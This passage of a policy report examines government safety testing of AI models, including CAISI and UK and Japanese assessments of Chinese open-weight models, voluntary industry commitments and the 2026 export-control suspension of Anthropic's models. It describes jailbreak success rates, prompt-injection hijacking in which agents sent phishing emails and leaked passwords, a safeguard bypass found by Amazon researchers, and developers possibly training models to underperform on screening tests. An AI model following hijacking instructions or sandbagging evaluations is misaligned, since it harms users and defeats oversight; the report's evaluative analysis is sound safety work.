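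The exemption could also discourage developers that have already decided to release a model's weights from taking the cautious step of hosting it first. If an American company offered a strong enough model through its own servers before releasing the weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai did, the model would be closed at first and might qualify for review. A company that released the weights on the first day, as Amazon did with Ergo, would be exempt. It is not publicly known how the framework treats a closed model whose weights will be released later. Officials could remove the problem by inviting developers to submit any model above the threshold, whatever the release plan.

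Closed developers can also complain of unequal treatment. Xinhua reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to go through review. These companies face delay, the risk of a leak and uncertainty about who may use their models first. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to worry more about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese rivals.

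The exemption is defensible while closed models are far ahead, because the strongest models bring the newest dangers. The largest closed developers can also absorb the cost of taking part, and they gain goodwill in Washington. The exemption is harder to defend when an open model and a closed model have the same ability. If an American company released an open model as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, the framework would exclude it but could cover a closed model with the same score, even though the open model would carry the greater risk.

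## Testing open models without the developer's cooperation

Officials need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, but anyone can test a model whose weights are public. To assess GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It tested DeepSeek's models the same way, without using either developer's own service.

### What testers gain and what they lack

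When testers run a model themselves, the developer never sees their questions, so private benchmarks stay private. The developer also can't give them a more cautious version than the public gets. A downloaded copy never changes, so other institutes can repeat the work. For example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for the 41 Chrome flaws used in the joint test of Kimi K3. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% of the available points in July 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured 21.0%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

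Testers who have the weights can also retrain a model as an attacker might, but governments have published little work of this kind. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

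Z.ai's next model showed how much a model can gain from additional training. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that all its gains came from later training, and that its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training, but CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2 as released gave little indication of what the same base model would be able to do by August.

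Without the developer's help, testers can also get the set-up wrong. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. Staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote in those tasks earned no points. They changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. If the staff had accepted the first score, they would have reported that one of the most dangerous open models was nearly harmless. A cooperating developer could have given them the right settings at the start.

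Outside testers know little about the training data either. NVIDIA, which offers GLM-5.2 to its customers, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Without that information, test scores are harder to interpret. All the flaws in ExploitBench are already public, and Japan's institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or had seen published ones in training. The difference matters because a model that only remembers old exploits is much less dangerous than one that can write new ones.

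The results also arrive after release, sometimes long after. On 2 October Japan's institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for download for about five weeks, and the institute did not publish its results for that model until 30 October. A developer that never agreed to a test also has not committed to fixing what the testers find.

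### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI published five such evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with UK AISI.

| Model | Tests | American comparison models | Time from release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | About 40 days for V3.1, over eight months for R1 |
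| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks and a censorship test | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Tested in April 2026, published 1 May |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks, plus tests of hijacking and safeguards | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and one simulated network | Leading closed models | 7 days, before the weights came out |

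Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that Commerce Department leaders left the results unpublished for months. Its author was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time.

DeepSeek's models did poorly in CAISI's tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

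Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement. In CAISI's tests, it scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek V3.1 had the same score, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated how many months the model trailed the frontier. It used a method from exam scoring, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

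p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

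GLM-5.2 had a more uneven record. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. None of 31 public hijacking attacks ever worked on it. It refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't. CAISI (2026) published these findings on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched a stronger model, Kimi K3.

K3 was an exception to the usual method because CAISI and UK AISI tested it while it was available only through a hosted service. They could run only some of their tests, which made their estimate of its overall hacking ability less certain. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps on a simulated corporate network,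 compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result applies to small, weakly protected organisations where the attacker already has a way in.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement and about 20 days after the weights came out. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. It gave the model an ExploitBench score of about 9.8 out of 16, counting the best of three attempts at each task. Japan's institute scored it 8.34 but allowed only one attempt, which probably explains part of the difference. In separate tests by the security firm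 Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Objections to the assessments

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, not eight. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but fell well behind it in hacking and abstract reasoning, so an average that gave mathematics more weight would shorten the lag. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests in advance, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. Some of the tests are also private, so a developer can't train a model on the answers. But CAISI still had to decide how much each subject should count, and it gave all five equal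 weight. For safety purposes, the hacking score alone is more useful than the average.

CAISI's choice of comparison models is also open to dispute. In its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that cost significantly more per token or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much cheaper V4 Pro is than the best-known American models. But GPT-5.4 mini has about the same ability as V4 Pro, so it is the American model that a buyer would realistically consider instead. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that it wasn't trying to make American models look good.

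A harder objection is that CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any safeguards Z.ai might add to its hosted service. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Z.ai's service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for assessing misuse, because an attacker can also download the model and run it without those safeguards, but it is less fair as advice to a company choosing between two hosted services.

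To compare raw ability, however, CAISI needed the American models' outer filters switched off, which an outsider can't easily do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. So although CAISI can test a Chinese model without its developer's help, it still relies on American developers to learn how far that model trails theirs.

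CAISI's assessments also have a political purpose. When the DeepSeek findings came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's remit includes comparing American systems with those of "adversaries", and it measures agreement with Communist Party positions alongside hacking and jailbreaks. But many of its findings do not suit that purpose, which is the best defence of its work. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, that V4 Pro was cheap and that Kimi K2 Thinking had few downloads. British and Japanese testers have also confirmed the main findings on hacking. The measurements seem sound, though the political language is a reason to ignore the press releases.

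### What a bad result can still change

Officials can warn people against using a model. Axios reported that the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered an advisory against using Chinese models. A warning could persuade a bank to choose another model, but it would not deter a criminal and might even help one find the free model that writes the best exploits.

The government can also change what it buys. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. A ban on a model that did badly in evaluation would directly affect only federal offices, though it could spread to their suppliers. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information, for example, began as advice and later became a condition of defence contracts.

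Hosts and cloud providers are the most promising place to apply pressure because few users own enough hardware to run the largest open models. A host can apply filters, check accounts, or refuse to offer a model. Providers currently take little responsibility for the safety of the open models they offer. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it, but its documentation now leaves safety evaluation of such models to the customer, according to Just Security. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The order would have given hosts a strong reason to test these models thoroughly or drop them.

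This pressure would not affect a group that runs the model on its own machines or on machines rented abroad. 日本時事新聞 reports that attackers have also put an open model on cloud servers they had broken into. In that case, the host's records would show a legitimate customer.

Faster patching avoids these difficulties because it protects people whatever model the attacker uses. Japan's institute proposes adding test results to the information that security teams already use to decide which flaws to fix first. When a model has built a working exploit for a flaw, the team would check whether its organization uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has been patched. The institute has not tested whether this improves decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw. But with this approach, test results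 are still useful when they arrive late. Running GLM-5.3 on the 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, so governments could afford to repeat such tests for many kinds of software.

### The proposal to test, standardize and restrict

The Just Security essay, which appeared after the release of Kimi K3, combines several of these measures into a policy for Chinese models. CAISI would test each important model and publish the results within days, if possible together with allied governments. This and CAISI's other regular work would cost $60 million a year, by the essay's estimate. NIST would then write standards with American developers, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Cloud providers would adopt the standards first, followed by federal buyers. Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop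 American firms from hosting models that failed. It could name individual developers, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, or restrict a whole category, as it did with Chinese connected vehicles in 2025.

Testing is the strongest part of the plan. The joint assessment of K3 took a week, and publishing results quickly would help customers and defenders even if the government never restricted anything.

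The standards would be harder to get right. According to the essay, any model that passed would be considered safe, open or closed, and no Chinese model would come close to passing. But GLM-5.2 already did fairly well against public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, so a later Chinese model might pass those parts. A standard for open models would also have to test them after hostile retraining, which the essay does not mention, and American open models might fail those tests too. The ideological test raises a different problem, because allied governments may more readily accept a finding that a model leaks passwords than a finding that it repeats objectionable opinions.

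Restrictions on hosting would protect a model's users more than the people it might be used to attack. A company whose coding assistant is easy to hijack would be safer if its cloud provider dropped the model. But an attacker with a private copy could still use it against a hospital, and the hospital's security staff might lose a cheap tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. The author accepts this limit and calls a rush to ban Chinese models "bound to fail".

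The plan also includes tighter chip controls and sanctions, with the stated aim of degrading China's AI developers. These measures weaken the case for treating the tests as neutral evidence. They would also give a company like Z.ai less reason to delay releasing its weights for safety work or to give foreign testers early access, which governments can't get by downloading a model.

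## Why developers join voluntary testing and what happens when they do not

Only a model's developer can show it to a government before release. Doing so takes time and means giving up some secrecy. In the United States, the August framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, a company could make little use of its new model in-house during the review.

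### What developers get in return

How a developer makes money largely determines whether testing is worth these drawbacks. Nobody has measured the incentives, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Incentive | Company that sells access | Company that gives weights away to sell chips or cloud services | University | Anonymous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with classified threats | Strong | Strong, but only before publication | Weak | None |
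| Government contracts | Strong | Strong for cloud services, weaker for chips | Weak | None |
| Reputation | Strong | Strong if the scheme admits open models | Moderate | None, or negative |
| Protection from blame | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | None |
| Early notice of official concerns | Strong | Strong if release plans can still change | Moderate | None |
| Fear of harsher action | Strong | Strong where the main business depends on officials | Moderate | Weak |

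Some government specialists know about attacks and weapons that they can discuss only with cleared staff. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help with one of these may have nobody else to ask. Governments also offer less secret help, such as the joint security research and technical discussions that Google DeepMind (2025) lists among the activities in its partnership with UK AISI. A company that sells access to its model can act on such advice at any time, while one that publishes the model's weights needs it before publication, and ideally before training, when it can still remove dangerous material from the data. Few university researchers have security clearances, and most want to publish what they learn, so unclassified help would suit them better.

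Government contracts are a less certain reward for joining. In a Skadden law firm alert, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out that the June order sets no penalty for staying out, but they say companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cyber resources or become trusted partners. This is the lawyers' prediction, since the order doesn't promise participants any contracts. If they are right, it matters a good deal to Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services to federal agencies, and less to Nvidia, which sells its chips mostly to private customers. Universities depend more on federal grants than on contracts.

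A developer could also use a government review to reassure customers. Nolan reports an argument that leaving open models out of the framework could hurt the companies that make them, because customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. But the benefit is limited because the government publishes neither its findings nor a list of the models it reviewed. Approval might even be a drawback for an anonymous group, since some people download altered models because they want a model that refuses nothing.

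After an incident, a court might ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care. A developer that had joined could cite the review as evidence of care, while one that had stayed out would have to explain why. But a review also creates records, and if testers had warned of a danger and the developer had released the model anyway, an injured person's lawyers would want to see the warning. The legal protection is therefore most useful to developers that expect a good result or are prepared to act on a bad one, and it doesn't matter to an anonymous group that nobody can find to sue.

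Early notice of official objections lets a company deal with them before it has promised customers a launch date. This should be even more useful to a company that publishes weights, because it can't correct a mistake after release, but it has to ask for testing early enough. Moonshot had already announced the release date for Kimi K3's weights when British and American testers published their findings.

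Fear of harsher action became a much stronger motive in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this an implicit threat to all future frontier models. The threat is most direct for a company whose models run on its own servers. Nvidia has a different reason to worry, because the same department decides which chips it may sell abroad. A university might fear losing its grants. Officials have little power over an anonymous group except through the sites that host its files.

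### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven of the companies signed on in July and the other eight in September. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders search their models for weaknesses, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

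Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

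| Company | Overall score | Credit for sharing information with government |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | No |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The average score was 53%. Companies that publish weights scored across most of the range, from Meta at 67% to Stability AI at 37%, so publishing weights does not seem to determine how well a company keeps its other promises. Size and early involvement mattered more. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and the July 2023 signatories averaged 69%.

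The last column is the most relevant to government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point because their agreements with the American institute gave it direct access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would probably earn the point now, because both signed testing agreements in May 2026. That would bring the total to four of the 16. The five companies that stand out in this group for publishing weights (Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI) would still not earn it, unless any of them has an unannounced agreement.

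These scores depend on what companies disclosed as much as on what they did. The companies promised to publish proof of their actions only in the commitment on public reporting, and some may have done more than they said. The clearest example is security, where eleven companies scored zero for protecting their weights, including all five of the publishers just named. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit only the 17% figure.

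A zero for weight security matters even for a company that plans to release its weights, because until publication its copy needs as much protection as any other developer's. If somebody steals the weights during a government test, neither the test result nor a planned delay can keep the model from spreading. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting commitments to each company's role, specifying what evidence would show that a commitment has been met, and requiring companies to report their progress publicly, for example after six months.

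The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific about severe risks. In ETO AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, signatories agreed to set risk thresholds in advance, keep their models below them and be appropriately transparent with outsiders, including governments. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025.

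METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published such policies. They include Meta, Cohere, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, all of which publish weights. The policies generally describe dangerous abilities, protection for the weights, limits on users' access and conditions for halting a release. A developer can no longer limit access to an open model once its weights are published, so the conditions for halting a release matter far more. A published policy also doesn't show that the company would follow it when a launch was at stake.

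A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it can be to hold a company to such promises. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published a six-page model card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. According to TIME, Google published no detailed information on its safety tests for over a month.

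In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments and objecting that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model. For five months, the public couldn't tell that the testing had taken place. Fortune (2025) judged that the 2023 commitments, which were also at issue, almost certainly covered the model.

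Google had called the first release a "preview" and promised a fuller report with the final version. The lawmakers asked it to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public could use it. Their definition is right for open models, because the label on a release makes no difference once people have downloaded the weights. That spring, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta did issue a model card for its open-weight Llama 4, but Nolan describes the card as about as brief as Google's.

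The 2023 commitments initially gave open developers even more leeway. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company whose open models always trailed the best closed ones could sign it without it ever applying to those models. The September version compared each new model with the same company's previous best, so it also covered developers that trailed the leaders.

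### Whether a developer can still refuse

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is the best evidence of how voluntary American testing is. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

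OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, although its own rules allowed it to go ahead. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company had found GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. OpenAI then proposed customers, and the government gave its views on them. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. The administration lifted its restrictions on 8 July, a day before the general launch.

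OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to teiss. A developer might readily accept testing but still resist a process that then lets officials choose who may buy its product.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That may explain why OpenAI accepted a delay it didn't want, but it doesn't explain why the company began cooperating. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

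Outside experts also doubt that a company in OpenAI's position could have refused. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the American scheme as "soft compliance". She says in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot really refuse. Ropes & Gray warns more mildly that companies that don't take part may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation, particularly if their competitors do.

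By September Altman sounded more content. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the government's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". The process may well have improved, but he was speaking around a G20 meeting where Lutnick interviewed him on stage, and a public complaint would have been unwise because Lutnick's department runs CAISI and issues export controls.

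Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". By reducing this uncertainty, published rules would help even companies that do not intend to refuse a test.

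Refusal is easier for other developers. Meta was not among the companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026, and there is no public sign that officials punished it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI that September without any known penalty from Britain. Some developers may stay out because they know too little about the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that this will keep companies that missed the August briefing from volunteering.

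The evidence suggests that an American company with a closed model near the frontier can legally decline a review but probably can't do so in practice. Developers of open models can decline easily, mostly because nobody is asking them to take part. That could change quickly if an American company announced an open model that alarmed officials.

### What could bring open-source developers in

The easiest step would be to invite open-source developers to take part. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what submission would involve. Stan suggests that briefing open-source developers would answer most of the complaint that secrecy favours the largest companies. Developers who know the rules in advance can plan for a review. For that, the government would have to publish at least the procedure, which it has so far refused to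 do.

Which agency invites developers to take part also matters. Ropes & Gray expects that developers outside the United States may worry about giving an unreleased model to the NSA, and that their own governments may object. CAISI, a civilian body that already tests models, would be easier for a European start-up or a university to work with.

Free testing would help small developers, though the tests themselves can be cheap to run, as they were when Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3. Staff time is a bigger problem, since a start-up with ten engineers can't send several of them to Washington for two weeks as OpenAI did. To be useful, a free service would need government engineers who could set up an unfamiliar model themselves. It would also have to cover hostile retraining, which costs much more, and taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for this on behalf of Meta or Nvidia. The government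 could charge large companies and test small developers' models for free.

A short, fixed deadline would address the fear that a test will turn into a ban. The period would start when the developer handed over a working model, and the developer could publish when it ended, whatever the result. The June order's 30 days do not guarantee this, because a stage restricted to trusted partners may follow. The drawback of a firm deadline is that testers will sometimes run out of time, or find something alarming and be unable to stop the release. Two weeks would probably be too short for hostile retraining, so developers could submit an earlier version for that work and leave only a final check for the last two weeks. This would go against the officials' August advice to submit models close to release.

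An exemption for small models would spare most universities and hobbyists. Lawmakers can base it on the size of the developer or the ability of the model. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses developer size and applies its outside assessments to "very large" frontier developers. A company can easily tell whether such a rule covers it, but the rule would miss a small team that took a large company's open model and trained it on a valuable collection of attacks. A rule based on ability would cover that team, but developers would have to test their models to learn whether they were exempt, and the American benchmarks are secret. Officials could publish a simple screening test for developers to run. Some developers would train their models to do badly on it, so the government would still need to spot-check models after release.

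Legal protection could address the worry about records. Ropes & Gray says that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may shield companies that exchange information about cyber threats through the new federal clearinghouse, but it advises them to check that what they share qualifies. A whole unreleased model may not qualify. Congress could also stop claimants from using a government test result against a developer that took part. People whom the model later harmed would then lose some of their best evidence, and the rule would protect even a developer that received a clear warning and published the model anyway. A fairer version would protect only developers that fixed the problem or gave the testers a written reason for not doing so.

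Conditions on public computing grants would suit universities best. The June order directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for projects that use AI to find software flaws, but Levi and colleagues mention no testing condition on that money. A government that gave a laboratory free computing time could require it to submit any model above a set level of ability for testing before publishing the weights. Few models would reach that level, since public grants rarely approach the cost of a leading model. The condition would do more good if it also covered projects that retrain strong open models on hazardous biology or attack code. Even then, a laboratory with private money could avoid it, and a slow review might let a rival group publish first.

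These offers would mean little to an anonymous group, which would have to identify itself to accept most of them. A testing institute could accept weights under a pseudonym, much as software companies accept reports of flaws from strangers. Some careful hobbyists might use such a service, but a criminal might also use it to find out how well a new hacking model worked. The institute would therefore have to keep the detailed scores to itself and tell the sender only whether it had found a serious danger.

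## Whether existing US executive powers can compel testing

A developer that turns down all of these offers can publish without a test unless a law stops it. The June 2026 order cannot require testing because it has a clause against licensing, but it leaves the government's other powers in place. The president could try export control, the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers or the government's position as a large customer. Congress designed none of these to make companies submit AI models for safety testing, but the administration has already used one of them to take two models off the market.

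### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Although Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing, the US government still directed it to suspend access after the launch.

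Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's account is that the flaw was narrow and the government overreacted. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

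Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, but he did not explain what had created the risk. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

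The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same tasks on older models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were right, Commerce had imposed a worldwide licence requirement over something a Chinese company's model could also do.

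On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal authority. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted and whether Commerce had tested all models against one standard. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

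Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American companies and agencies and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

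On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable became available again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists the three commitments in his final letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

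Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and staff to help them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

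CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI thought so of the old ones, it is harder to see why the emergency order was necessary. The episode did produce a promise of testing before release, but Lutnick's three published commitments do not include a specific duty to submit models, so it is unclear whether refusing a test would count as a breach. Anthropic would be taking a considerable risk by refusing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which another shutdown could have spoiled.

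### The legal basis for the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. A company may need a licence even if nothing leaves the country, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule does not apply to permanent residents.

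Companies normally check a public control list to see whether a product needs an export licence. BIS can also privately notify a single company, through an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to China, and has often followed them with public rules. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered almost everybody who was not American.

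Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members pointed out that the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had done either. The second is a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person in the world.

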